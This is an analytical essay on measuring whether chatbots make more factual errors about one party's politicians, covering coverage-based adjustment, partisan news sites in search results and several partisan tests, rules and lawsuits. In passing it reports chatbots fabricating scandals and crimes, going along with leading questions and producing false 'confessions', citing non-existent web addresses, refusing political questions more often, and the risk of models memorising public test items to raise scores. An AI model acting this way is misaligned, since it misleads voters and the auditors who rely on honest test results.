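The facts a model has seen can be used to estimate how often it will be wrong, through a method Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a body of text states politicians' birthplaces 1,000 times, and 100 of those statements are the only mention of that politician's birthplace. Turing's method estimates that the next statement of this kind has about a 10% chance of concerning a politician whose birthplace hasn't come up at all. If many politicians appear only once, and so were nearly left out of the sample, many others were probably missed. A model that always answers will get nearly all of the missing birthplaces wrong.

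If 5% of the facts about party A's politicians and 20% of the facts about party B's appear only once in the training data, the model should get at least about 5% of questions about party A's politicians and 20% of questions about party B's wrong.

The argument assumes that people ask about politicians in the same proportions as the text mentions them, but voters may ask about a local candidate more than press coverage would suggest. Its minimum error rate also applies only to a model that always answers, and developers can train a model to abstain. In an earlier version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) write that there is no statistical reason for pre-training to cause errors on facts that tend to appear several times or facts that follow rules.

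If a party is disciplined, a model can guess most of its members' votes from their party affiliation. Coverage should therefore matter less for questions about votes than for questions about birthplaces. The guess will fail for members who often break with their party, so a model might make more errors about them than about equally obscure loyalists.

### Which politicians have less coverage

*Wikipedia and Westminster* (Agarwal, Redi and colleagues, 2020) studied the Wikipedia pages of all 650 members of the UK Parliament elected in 2017. The pages had an average of 29 citations but a median of 19, so a minority of members had far more than the rest. Edits tended to follow elections and scandals. Of the sentences that needed a citation, 18% lacked one in sections on early life and career, compared with 5% to 7% in the best-sourced sections, which included controversies. A model trained on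 these pages would learn from better-sourced text about a member's controversies than about their early life and career.

This is better evidence of unequal coverage among individual members than between parties. The researchers found no significant difference between parties in how well the pages cited their claims, but the sources differed. Among citations to news outlets with a known lean, the median share from left-leaning outlets was 70% on Labour members' pages and 40% on Conservative members' pages. Volunteers who edited several members' pages tended to specialize in one party.

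Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, compared parties directly. They measured how well ten models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families could predict the parties' own texts. A language model gives every text a probability, $P$. For a text of $C$ characters, the number of bits per character is

$$-\frac{1}{C}\log_2 P$$

A high number means the text is hard for the model to predict. Longer texts are easier to predict, so Lerner and Yvon selected texts with a similar mix of lengths from each party. They then ranked five families of parties in each of ten languages, using election manifestos from 2018 onwards. The family with the most predictable texts got 4 points and the one with the least predictable got 0, so a family with no advantage would average 2.

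| Party family | Average points, range across ten models |
|---|---|
| Social democratic | 3.0–3.3 |
| Conservative | 2.4–3.1 |
| Socialist and other left | 1.5–2.2 |
| Liberal | 1.5–2.0 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4–0.8 |

Nationalist and radical-right parties came last almost everywhere, but the other parties' scores didn't fall steadily from left to right. A second test, on speeches in the European Parliament from 2009 to 2011, gave a different order. The models predicted the large centre-left and centre-right groups best, and did worse on the Greens and the liberals. Lerner and Yvon conclude that models favour the traditional parties of left and right over smaller ones, but Europe of Freedom and Democracy, a small Eurosceptic group on the right, scored almost as well as the two largest groups.

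The rankings barely changed between the base models and their fine-tuned versions, so the pattern probably comes from pre-training. Less text from or about nationalist parties could explain it, as could unusual vocabulary, but nobody outside the companies can check because the training data is secret. Lerner and Yvon cite research by Ceron and colleagues that found mostly left-leaning material in training data, but that wouldn't explain why conservative parties did better than socialist ones.

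Lerner and Yvon also found that models translate a party's speeches less well when the speeches are harder for them to predict. They didn't test factual errors, and there is some reason to doubt that the same link holds there, since a party's positions can be easy to learn even when its texts are hard to predict word for word. In the German study of leading questions, GPT-4o was most accurate about the far-right AfD.

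### From the raw gap to the adjusted gap

Suppose two parties have 200 politicians each, and an auditor asks the same number of questions about each one. The model gives false answers to 4% of questions about well-covered politicians and 20% of questions about obscure ones, regardless of party.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Well-covered politicians (4% false) | 150 | 50 |
| Obscure politicians (20% false) | 50 | 150 |
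| Overall error rate | 8% | 16% |

The raw gap is 8 percentage points, and the adjusted gap is zero.

Real coverage doesn't come in two sizes, and it goes along with office and seniority. An auditor can allow for all of these at once with a regression:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{party}_i + \beta_2\log_{10}(\text{mentions}_i) + \beta_3\,\text{office}_i + \beta_4\,\text{seniority}_i + u_i + v_j$$

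Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the model's answer to question $j$ about politician $i$ is false, and $p_{ij}/(1-p_{ij})$ is the odds of a false answer. Party is 0 for A and 1 for B. Mentions are the number of documents about the politician (plus one, if some politicians have none), office could be 1 for national politicians and 0 for local ones, and seniority is years in office. The term $u_i$ allows for politicians about whom the model makes more errors than the other terms predict, perhaps because they share a name with someone else. The term $v_j$ does the same for hard questions.

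The regression uses the logarithm of mentions because ten more articles matter a lot for a politician who has ten but hardly at all for one who has 10,000. Using the logarithm also produces the kind of S-shaped curve that *Predictable Confabulations* found.

The coefficient $\beta_1$ measures the adjusted gap. Suppose that in the example each well-covered politician has 1,000 mentions and each obscure one has 10, with no differences in office or seniority. The odds of a false answer are 1 to 24 for the well-covered politicians and 1 to 4 for the obscure ones, so a hundredfold increase in mentions divides the odds by six. The regression would give $\beta_2 = -0.90$ and $\beta_1 = 0$. If $\beta_1$ were 0.3 instead, the odds would be 1.35 times as high for party B, so a politician with a 10% error rate as a member of party A would have a 13% error rate as a member of party B.

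The auditor has to treat the $u_i$ as random variation around zero. If the regression fitted a separate, unrestricted value for each politician, those values would absorb the party gap, because nobody in the data belongs to both parties.

The regression is less reliable when few politicians in the two parties have similar numbers of mentions. If party B has no politicians with more than 100 mentions, the data can't show how the model would treat a famous one, so the regression has to rely on an assumption. Matching each politician with a similar one from the other party avoids that assumption, but it leaves out those who have no match.

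### Counting mentions when the training data is secret

Most companies don't publish their training data, so an auditor can't count how often it mentions each politician and might instead use counts from public collections of web text. Kandpal and colleagues counted the relevant documents for each trivia question in five such collections. When they ranked the questions by these counts, the correlations between collections were between 0.87 and 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. A public collection may therefore be a good guide to an unpublished one. The agreement could be weaker for state legislators, because much of the journalism about them is in local newspapers that one company may have licensed and another may not.

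Wikipedia page views are easier to collect, which is partly why Mallen and colleagues chose them, but they measure readers' interest rather than the amount of text. Agarwal and colleagues found that views of members' pages rose sharply around elections and ministerial resignations, so an auditor should average them over several years. Articles and views from after the model's training cutoff shouldn't count unless the model can search the web.

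For rarely documented facts about a politician, the auditor should count documents that contain both the name and the fact. A senator might have 50,000 mentions, of which only two concern a first campaign for the state legislature. Kandpal and colleagues found that for the rarest facts, with fewer than five relevant documents, the number of documents about the person no longer predicted whether the model was right. Accuracy depended instead on how often the person and the answer appeared together.

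Even the better count is only approximate. The researchers read 300 of the documents their program had marked as relevant and found that 33% contained the answer and another 27% contained something useful. Common names also make counting harder, because a program has to decide which Mike Johnson an article is about.

Mistakes in the count add noise and can also leave a false party gap behind. Suppose that in the example with 200 politicians per party, the auditor's measure misclassifies 20% of each party's well-covered politicians as obscure and 20% of its obscure politicians as well-covered.

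| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled well covered | 130 politicians, 5.2% false | 70 politicians, 10.9% false |
| Labelled obscure | 70 politicians, 13.1% false | 130 politicians, 18.8% false |

Party B's error rate is now nearly 6 points higher in both groups, although the true adjusted gap is zero. The label "well covered" is wrongly applied to more obscure politicians in party B because party B has more of them. The auditor would remove less than a third of the raw gap and might report the rest as bias. Using several measures of coverage together would reduce the problem, and an auditor should test how much the adjusted gap changes from one measure to another.

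### When adjustment removes the bias in dispute

Even with an accurate count, the auditor faces the harder question of whether to adjust for coverage at all. Party B's politicians might have little coverage because most of them are new. Coverage is then a *confounder*, a separate cause of errors that happens to differ between the parties, and adjusting for it makes the comparison fairer.

But newspapers might also write less about party B's politicians because of their party, or the developer might have left out of the training data the news sites that cover party B most. Coverage is then a *mediator*, a step in the process by which party leads to errors. Adjusting for it removes the effect that party B is complaining about. The regression would give $\beta_1 = 0$ in all of these cases, and an auditor couldn't distinguish them from the audit's data alone.

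An auditor can make progress by adjusting in stages and reporting the gap at each one. The numbers here are invented.

| Adjusted for | Gap | What the gap can still include |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 points | Everything |
| Office and seniority | 6 points | Media attention, the developer's choice of data, later training |
| Those and public coverage | 3 points | The developer's choice of data, later training |
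| Those and mentions in the training data | 0 points | Later training |

Public coverage means articles in a newspaper archive or another collection that the developer didn't select. The relevant figure is 6 points if party B complains that the press ignores it and chatbots make the result worse, 3 points if it complains that the developer excluded its news sites, and zero if it complains that the developer trained the model to treat the party's politicians differently. Researchers outside the company can usually complete only the first three rows, because the fourth requires the real training data.

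The steps are only estimates of each factor's contribution. The 3 points between the second and third rows measure the effect of media attention only if nothing else affects both coverage and errors. A scandal could affect both, since it attracts reporters and gives a model more to get wrong.

Developers have a reasonable but partial defence when coverage explains the whole gap, because they can't train a model on articles that nobody wrote. Any model will have less information about a first-term legislator than about a party leader. But developers have a lot of influence over whether a model guesses or declines to answer when it lacks information. GPT-4 gave fewer false answers about obscure subjects in *Head-to-Tail* because it declined more often. A developer whose model guesses instead is partly responsible for the errors.

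An auditor could avoid the problem of unequal coverage by inventing politicians and assigning each one a party at random. None of them would have any coverage, so if a model made up more scandals for one party's invented politicians, the party label would have to be the cause. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models behaved much the same when asked about things that don't exist as when asked about rare things that do. The test would therefore provide some evidence about obscure politicians but little about famous ones.

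### Fame and rumours

More coverage doesn't always mean fewer errors, because famous politicians attract rumours, hoaxes and attacks that a model can learn along with the facts. In City & State's test, Meta AI seemed less likely to attribute false scandals to famous politicians, but it had made up those scandals rather than repeating ones already in circulation.

As mentions of a politician increase, a model's errors about dates and offices might fall while its errors about scandals rise. A regression with a single coefficient for mentions would average these two effects, which can cancel out. An auditor can avoid this by estimating the effect of coverage separately for each type of question.

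Counting mentions also gives a correction and a smear equal weight. Suppose each party's politicians have 1,000 mentions, but 200 of those about party B's politicians come from sites that publish false stories. A model may then make more errors about party B's politicians, and adjusting for the number of mentions won't explain the gap. Whether to adjust for source quality too raises the same dispute as before, since one party's supporters may be publishing the false stories.

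### Partisan sites in search results

Web search can make up for missing training data. Mallen and colleagues found that a small model given a relevant Wikipedia passage outperformed GPT-3 without one on questions about the least popular subjects. But misleading search results sometimes made large models less accurate about popular subjects. Search therefore helps most with politicians who have little coverage in the training data, but answers about them also depend most on what the search finds.

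Much of the coverage of local candidates comes from political operatives. NewsGuard's analysts tested seven chatbots with election questions involving twelve partisan websites designed to look like local newspapers, six on the left and six on the right. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer identified a site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, one of these sites was the only source named in the text.

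ChatGPT cited the sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. That difference is probably real, but each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so the order of the five in between is not reliable. The overall rate is likely to be higher than for election questions in general because the questions involved the twelve sites. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells ratings of news sources, but that is not a reason to dismiss its counts.

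Chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning sites published much more often, so the gap may not reflect a preference for the left. If those sites published three times as many relevant articles, the chatbots would have cited both sides at about the same rate per article.

The analysts wrote that voters are getting "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries", as quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026). That claim goes further than their figures, which count citations, because a chatbot can cite a partisan site for a candidate's correct age. An audit of accuracy would have to check the claims taken from these sites and the facts the sites left out.

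Huo's NPR investigation, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026), describes ten sites that each promote one Democrat in a competitive race for the House of Representatives. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the Democrat Sean McCann. When NPR asked which candidates in the district cared about affordability, ChatGPT's answer put McCann first, described his published plan as the most detailed, and linked to the Beacon. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those in the test. Google's products did not promote the sites. Huo could not establish who runs them, and the House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement.

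ChatGPT's statement about McCann may even have been true. Sites like the Beacon could lower a model's error rate for the candidates they promote, because they supply detailed, easily found answers about policy. The model's answers about an opponent with no such site would be vaguer and perhaps contain more errors. The difference in coverage would then come directly from partisan effort, and an auditor who adjusted for coverage would remove the effect of that effort from the comparison.

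### Giving every model the same articles

An audit that uses live search can't easily separate what the search engine found from what the model did with it. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) presents TRACE, software that lets a researcher hold the search results constant and change one part of the system at a time. In a test on the 2026 midterms, Hagar asked six OpenAI and Anthropic models five questions, with a pool of ten articles for each question. Each pool had three articles each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, plus one that made a false claim or promoted a conspiracy theory. For a question about Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, this tenth article attributed views about the September 11 attacks to him that he had not expressed.

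Hagar scored the first three articles that each answer cited, from −1 if all came from left-leaning outlets to +1 if all came from right-leaning ones. Even with a balanced pool of articles, all six models' citations leaned left, from −0.10 for Claude Fable 5.1 to −0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The search engine can't explain this, because Hagar gave every model the same articles and shuffled their order.

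That doesn't prove that the models prefer left-leaning outlets as such. Hagar took most of the articles from those that chatbots had already cited when answering the same questions. For three of the five questions, too few of these were right-leaning, so Hagar had to find others by hand, and those may have fit the questions less well. Swapping the outlets' names while keeping the text the same would test whether the models prefer the outlets themselves.

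The OpenAI models never cited a false article. When given no information about the user, Claude Opus 5.5 cited one in 24% of its answers, Sonnet 5.5 in 26% and Fable 5.1 in 6%. The Claude models cited about seven of the ten articles in a typical answer, compared with about three for the OpenAI models, so they had more chances to include a false one. An answer can also cite an article without endorsing it.

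Adding a one-sentence note about the user to the system's memory changed the results. With a note that the user distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election, Opus 5.5 cited the false article in 54% of its answers. A note that the user was a Republican moved citations to the right by 0.125 on Hagar's scale, which is about the same as replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one in every five answers. A note that the user was a Democrat had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

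Hagar measured citations rather than errors, but an accuracy audit could use the same method. Suppose a model with live search gives false answers to 6% of questions about party A's candidates and 12% of those about party B's. The auditor then gives the model nine articles about each candidate, with the same mix of outlets for both parties, and the rates become 6% and 7%. That would suggest most of the gap came from the search results. If the rates stayed at 6% and 12%, the auditor would have to examine the model itself or differences in the articles' quality.

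Article pools are hard to build when candidates are obscure. Only nine articles may exist about a first-time candidate, while the auditor must choose nine from thousands about a senator. Drawing the senator's articles at random from each group of outlets would at least prevent the auditor from picking the most accurate ones.

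## How audit results are used in partisan disputes

Many public claims that chatbots favor one party come from advocates who already suspected it. Their tests range from a single question to a 100-question study with published data, and a test's size has had little to do with its effect. In June 2025, a conservative group typed one question into six chatbots. Sixteen days later, a state attorney general cited the answers in letters threatening four companies.

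### Gemini's list of senators

In March 2026, critics of Google claimed that Gemini had named only Republican senators as violating its hate-speech policy. The OECD's *Google Gemini AI Accused of Political Bias in Hate Speech Moderation*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists Rick Scott, Tom Cotton and Marsha Blackburn among those senators.

This claim implies a comparison between the parties, because Gemini could have named Democrats. But a short list can include only one party by chance. If a model picked three names at random from a Senate with 53 Republicans, all three would be Republicans about 14% of the time. With five names, the chance is about 4%. Asking the same question 50 times would show whether the pattern was stable, but the OECD entry includes neither the prompt nor Gemini's answer, so a reader can't repeat the test.

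Even if the pattern were stable, counting the model's errors would require someone to compare the senators' statements with the policy and read Democrats' statements just as strictly. Asking which senators broke the policy also presumes that some did, and a model that tends to go along with its users will supply names.

An AI system wrote the OECD entry's summary and classified the event as an "AI incident" in which harm had already occurred. The page carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views. The entry gives no evidence beyond the accusation, but anyone who counts the incidents in the database will include it.

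### The Media Research Center's questions

The Media Research Center (MRC), the conservative group behind NewsBusters, has published a series of chatbot tests. In the best known, its technology arm, MRC Free Speech America (2025), asked six chatbots on June 23, 2025, to rank the five most recent presidents by how good they had been on antisemitism. Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta AI ranked Donald Trump last. According to the Washington Examiner, Grok and the Chinese model DeepSeek ranked him first, and Microsoft's Copilot declined to answer.

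The comparison covers five presidents, two of them Republicans, and one prompt. MRC reported the training cutoff dates the chatbots gave, which could have mattered because some chatbots had no data on Trump's second term. But the dates don't explain the results, since Gemini and Grok gave dates only a month apart and ranked Trump at opposite ends. A ranking of presidents on antisemitism also has no correct answer to check, which is a larger problem. The test shows that the chatbots disagreed, but it can't show which of them was wrong.

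MRC's other tests have different weaknesses. On October 9, 2025, MRC Free Speech America asked five chatbots who was responsible for the peace deal between Israel and Hamas, and complained that ChatGPT and Meta AI played down Trump's role. Trump had announced the deal only the day before, so the answers depended heavily on which news stories each chatbot found. NewsBusters' *Woke AI Fights Back, Attacks Trump* describes a July 2025 test in which researchers asked seven chatbots to say in one word whether various leaders were good at their jobs. That test included presidents of both parties and changed only the name and title. But like Convovo's forced voting recommendations, it required chatbots to give an opinion they might not otherwise give.

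In 2026, Fox News reported MRC's criticisms alongside a test of its own. Fox asked three chatbots for "the latest major developments" involving Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine, and concluded that they had largely ignored a controversy over his old Reddit posts. By Fox's own account, however, ChatGPT said the posts were back at the center of the campaign, Gemini mentioned scrutiny of his "past online footprint", and Claude cited a post in which he said he had become a communist. The omissions were mostly details of posts that Fox had reported that week.

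That may be a fair complaint about omissions, especially for Gemini. But Fox didn't report asking the same question about a Republican with a recent scandal, and it published only parts of the answers. Google replied that Gemini "is designed to offer neutral responses" that favor no ideology or candidate. This reply describes Google's intent and, like Fox's test, includes no comparison between the parties.

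### Just Facts' 100 questions

Just Facts, a research group whose founder has long criticized left-wing claims about policy, released a much more careful study in August 2026. The group's president, James Agresti, describes it in *Artificial Ignorance*, published in Issues & Insights. Just Facts wrote 100 multiple-choice questions, each designed to draw out a falsehood popular on one political side, and used new accounts to put them to paid versions of four chatbots.

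| Correct answers | Questions aimed at falsehoods from the right | Questions aimed at falsehoods from the left |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 94% | 75% |
| Gemini | 91% | 76% |
| Claude | 91% | 81% |
| Grok | 73% | 84% |

Agresti's group planned its analysis before collecting any answers and published the plan, questions, replies and evidence for each correct answer. Most of the other tests described here come with none of these. Agresti also acknowledges that only ChatGPT's gap was statistically significant.

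One interested group chose both the questions and the correct answers, which weakens the audit. The published percentages and the total of 74 wrong answers are consistent with a split of 67 questions about falsehoods from the left and 33 about falsehoods from the right. Reporting the two sets separately accounts for the unequal numbers but not for any difference in difficulty, and each answer in the smaller set moves its score by 3 points. If the questions about the left's falsehoods were harder, an even-handed chatbot would show the same kind of gap as ChatGPT.

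Wording can make a question harder without making its answer wrong. One question asked what share of households with children have a child who goes hungry because of poverty "on an average day", and the correct answer was less than 1%. The share would be higher for hunger at any time during a year, and a different group might have thought that question fairer. Another question asked whether total death rates in the main trials of two COVID-19 vaccines were higher with the vaccine or the placebo. Claude chose the vaccine, and the death rate in that group was 13% higher. Just Facts counted the answer as a falsehood from the right because the difference was not statistically significant, but a more lenient scorer could have accepted it.

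The comparison between chatbots is stronger evidence than any one chatbot's gap between the two question sets. All four got the same questions, so difficulty can't explain why Grok did 21 points worse than ChatGPT on one set and 9 points better on the other. These two models probably differ in which side's falsehoods they accept, but the study can't establish which of them, if either, is neutral.

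Agresti cites the results against the scholar Thilo Hagendorff's argument that a model trained to be honest and harmless will inevitably lean left, partly because accuracy is an ideal associated with the left. Wrong answers that favor the left would count against that argument, but only if the questions were equally hard. Just Facts asked five PhDs to review the study, and the four who replied were favorable. A critic from the left with an equal say over the questions would have been a better check. The questions were about policy, so the study provides little evidence about errors concerning politicians.

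### ChatGPT and Democratic challengers

Complaints from the left have a similar sampling problem. In *How AI Candidate Comparisons Hurt Democratic Challengers*, Labandibar (2026) argues that ChatGPT's "neutral side-by-side comparison" of candidates favors Republicans in office. Labandibar volunteers for Swing Blue Alliance, a group that helps Democratic candidates improve chatbots' answers about them.

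The main example is Ohio's 7th congressional district. ChatGPT described the Republican incumbent's tenure, committees and legislation, then noted that the Democratic challenger had no record in Congress. Labandibar writes that ChatGPT may leave out a House ethics investigation into allegations of domestic abuse against the incumbent. If it does, the omission is serious because the allegations had become a major issue in the race. The other example is a Pennsylvania state senate race in which ChatGPT presented the Republican incumbent's bill on local minimum wages as an option for voters.

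Both incumbents are Republicans, so the examples can't separate the effect of party from the effect of incumbency. Suppose ChatGPT mentions a known scandal for 50% of incumbents and 70% of challengers, whatever their party. If all the incumbents in a sample belonged to one party and all the challengers to the other, the incumbents' party would appear to have a 20-point advantage. Labandibar partly concedes this by telling readers that ChatGPT "is programmed to favor incumbents." The group's software runs hundreds of queries, but the article includes only fragments of the answers.

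An incumbent advantage could plausibly come from the sources chatbots cite rather than from party or programming. Caucus AI found that chatbots cite official government sites much more often than campaign sites, according to a description of the podcast episode *Are Democrats Ready for Our First Truly AI Election?* Incumbents of both parties have official sites, which challengers usually lack. Democrats could still reasonably complain about the raw gap if Republicans hold more of the contested seats.

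Labandibar also quotes OpenAI's election policy, under which ChatGPT should not "conceal relevant facts or viewpoints" to nudge users. The policy is a useful standard for judging the Ohio answers, but not evidence that ChatGPT meets that standard.

### How a selected sample misleads

Advocates can mislead readers with accurate quotations by publishing only the answers that are unfair to their own side. Suppose a conservative group and a progressive group each put 40 questions to six chatbots and get 240 answers. If 5% of the answers are unfair to Republicans and another 5% are unfair to Democrats, each group can publish 12 genuine examples of unfairness to its own side.

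Nothing shows that MRC or Labandibar discarded answers that didn't suit them. But readers can't rule it out without a list of everything the testers asked, which is why Just Facts' advance plan is valuable.

An audit that covers only one side's politicians can't show whether a model makes more errors about that side, however many politicians it includes. *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (WTOP, 2026) reports that Run For Something, a progressive group, built a tool to track what ChatGPT says about the roughly 400 candidates it endorsed. The tool could help the group correct errors about its candidates, but the group would need to test a similar set of opponents before claiming that ChatGPT was less accurate about progressives.

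*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports that the *Washington Post* asked six chatbots for voter guides for an address in every US county. Among more than 3,000 guides, the reporters found a US Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist and local politicians in Wyoming listed as candidates for federal office. Because the reporters sampled places instead of handpicking cases, neither party could say that they had gone looking for errors about its politicians.

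### The federal rules on "unbiased" AI

Claims of bias matter more when a government can act on them. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

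*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), memorandum M-26-04 from the director of the Office of Management and Budget, explains how agencies should apply the order. It covers new contracts and, where practicable, existing ones. National security systems are exempt, but the memorandum encourages agencies to apply it to those systems as well. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their procurement rules, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

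| | What a vendor has to disclose |
|---|---|
| Always | Acceptable use policy; a summary document on the model, system or data; user guides; a way for users to report biased or untruthful answers |
| If the agency asks for more | Training steps that affect accuracy; hidden instructions; content filters; results and methods of bias tests; changes made to satisfy foreign governments; changes by a reseller |

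Vought advises agencies not to demand highly sensitive material such as a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Vendors must comply to be eligible and to be paid, and an agency can end the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation.

The memorandum does not set a maximum error rate or require a comparison between parties. It gives "prompt pairs" on political topics as an example of a bias test, but a vendor can meet the minimum requirements without running one. Agencies must also let their employees report answers that break the rules, so a single bad answer can lead to a complaint, as it can in public.

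Individual agencies can go further. In May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* added a contract clause under which a model's default answers may not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Contractors must test for bias, recheck compliance every year and fix problems at their own expense. If they don't fix them in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend the tool or terminate the contract. The clause exempts contractors that run the department's laboratories.

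The two texts could lead to different verdicts on the same model. For example, a model might make more errors about one party's politicians entirely because of unequal coverage. It could satisfy the order's rule against partisan judgments, since the developer didn't intentionally encode any. An official could still decide that the model violates the department's clause because its default answers disadvantage that party. Neither text specifies whether to use the raw gap in errors or the gap adjusted for coverage.

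Critics of the order object to who will decide what counts as neutral. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* notes that the order's definition of ideological bias includes concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias. Schaul (2026) reports fears among Democrats that the order could tilt AI to the right, in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* Every current model makes errors about someone, so an administration that wanted to punish a vendor could probably find a wrong answer to use as justification.

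### Missouri's letters

On July 9, 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about MRC's ranking test. In *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, his office called the ranking "a straightforward historical question" and said the chatbots had given misleading answers to it. MRC Free Speech America later took credit for prompting the investigation.

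In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) wrote that Copilot was one of three chatbots that had rated Trump "dead last", but Copilot was the only chatbot in MRC's test that declined to answer. Bailey cited only MRC's article for the ranking, so the mistake suggests that nobody in the office checked the letter against the article or repeated the test.

Bailey argued that the companies might be deceiving consumers by presenting their chatbots as factual, which could violate Missouri's consumer protection law. He also suggested in the letters that the companies could lose the legal immunity that federal law gives to sites hosting other people's content if their chatbots gave biased answers. He asked each company for all documents on how it suppressed or demoted information, and for the reasons its chatbot had ranked Trump unfavorably.

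Legal scholars quoted in Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* thought the companies would win in court. Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago said a state can't use the threat of a consumer protection case to change how a company's product ranks a president. Evelyn Douek of Stanford called the fraud theory "so performatively ridiculous that calling a lawyer is almost a mistake". Platformer also noted that Bailey had sent no letter to xAI, whose Grok had ranked Trump first in MRC's test and had recently praised Hitler.

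But Douek added that the law matters little if companies would rather appease officials than fight them. The letters asked for voluntary answers and did not start a lawsuit. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft either declined to comment to Platformer or didn't respond. Bailey has since left office. The website of the current attorney general, Catherine Hanaway, lists the announcement among Bailey's old press releases, and it is unclear whether the state is still pursuing the demands.

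### Starbuck's lawsuits

Robby Starbuck, the activist whose case Blackburn raised with Google, sued Meta in April 2025 over false AI answers about himself. He settled that August, then became an adviser to the company on AI bias. In October 2025, he sued Google in Delaware over 22 answers from its AI products. They included accusations of rape, a criminal record and a role in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. Starbuck says all of it was invented, and Google doesn't contend that any of it was true.

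On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Starbuck is a public figure, so he has to prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. He says he warned Google repeatedly, including twice through its legal department shortly before the answers he is suing over. Google replied that Starbuck hadn't identified who saw the statements, that its products carry warnings about accuracy, and that he hadn't shown that it had the required state of mind.

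Starbuck bases part of his case on the AI's output about itself. He alleges that it generated admissions of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people Google's executives disagree with politically, and of giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck can't argue that the AI regularly produces falsehoods and then rely on those admissions. Adams let the allegations stand only because a Delaware plaintiff at this stage has to show that a claim is possible, not probable.

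The confession is very weak evidence of intent. Pressing a language model about bias makes a confession more likely, whether or not the confession is true. Unless the product had access to Google's internal records, it could not determine how many users saw a falsehood or why engineers made their choices.

The case was still pending when Calvert wrote about it in September 2026. No court has decided whether Google is liable. In an earlier case in Georgia, OpenAI defeated a defamation claim over a ChatGPT answer, but only after both sides had gathered evidence, including evidence about the warnings users saw.

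A win for Starbuck wouldn't show that Google's AI makes more errors about one party than the other, because a defamation case depends on whether a company is responsible for false statements about one person. However, the lawsuit could force Google to hand over internal documents about whether anyone intended to harm conservatives, which no outside audit can reveal.

### Patches, refusals and published tests

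A company under political pressure can fix the answer that caused the complaint without fixing the model. In July 2025, a user on X asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Brookings recounts that Elon Musk called this "idiotic" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, a new version gave low birth rates as the answer. A company could probably change a disputed answer about a politician just as quickly.

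Patches can also create the gap they were supposed to remove. Suppose a chatbot invents scandals about 20 of 200 politicians in each party. Party A complains more loudly, and the company blocks all questions about eight of party A's affected politicians. The chatbot now invents scandals about 12 of party A's politicians and 20 of party B's. An audit would find more fabrications about party B, and users could not get answers about eight of party A's politicians. Later tests of the names in the original complaint would make the chatbot look much better than it is.

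Making a chatbot refuse more political questions is another easy way for a company to respond to political pressure. When Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots, Gemini refused consistently, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than the previous version. Brookings suggests that Anthropic may have added safeguards, but the quizzes can't show whether political pressure was the reason. The study found little sign that mainstream chatbots other than Grok had moved right to please the new administration, and even Grok scored left of center on one of the two quizzes. Refusing doesn't always protect a company from complaints, since Microsoft received a letter even though Copilot had declined to rank the presidents.

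A published test becomes less useful over time. Many of Just Facts' questions and answers were online before its study, and Grok and Claude cited the group's website in some replies. Now that the whole set is public, a future model could score 100% by finding or memorizing the answers. A developer could also deliberately train a model on the questions, and would have a commercial reason to if a government contract depended on the score.

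Campaigns have also started trying to influence chatbots' answers. Swing Blue Alliance offers candidates techniques that resemble search engine optimization. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes research for a Democratic-aligned public relations firm on how voters use chatbots to learn about candidates. If one party does more of this work, later audit results may partly reflect the difference in effort.

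### The case for partisan audits

Advocates find failures that other people miss, because they know their own side's politicians and have a reason to keep looking. Blackburn's complaint exposed a fabricated crime, and Starbuck's lawsuit documented many more. MRC reported that ChatGPT's answers in January 2026 denied the assassination of Charlie Kirk, the conservative activist killed in September 2025. The most likely cause is that the model's training ended before his death and it didn't search the web, but users still received a false answer. Just Facts found that the four chatbots had cited 86 web addresses that showed no sign of ever having existed. Each of these findings is worth acting on, whether or not the other party has the same problem.

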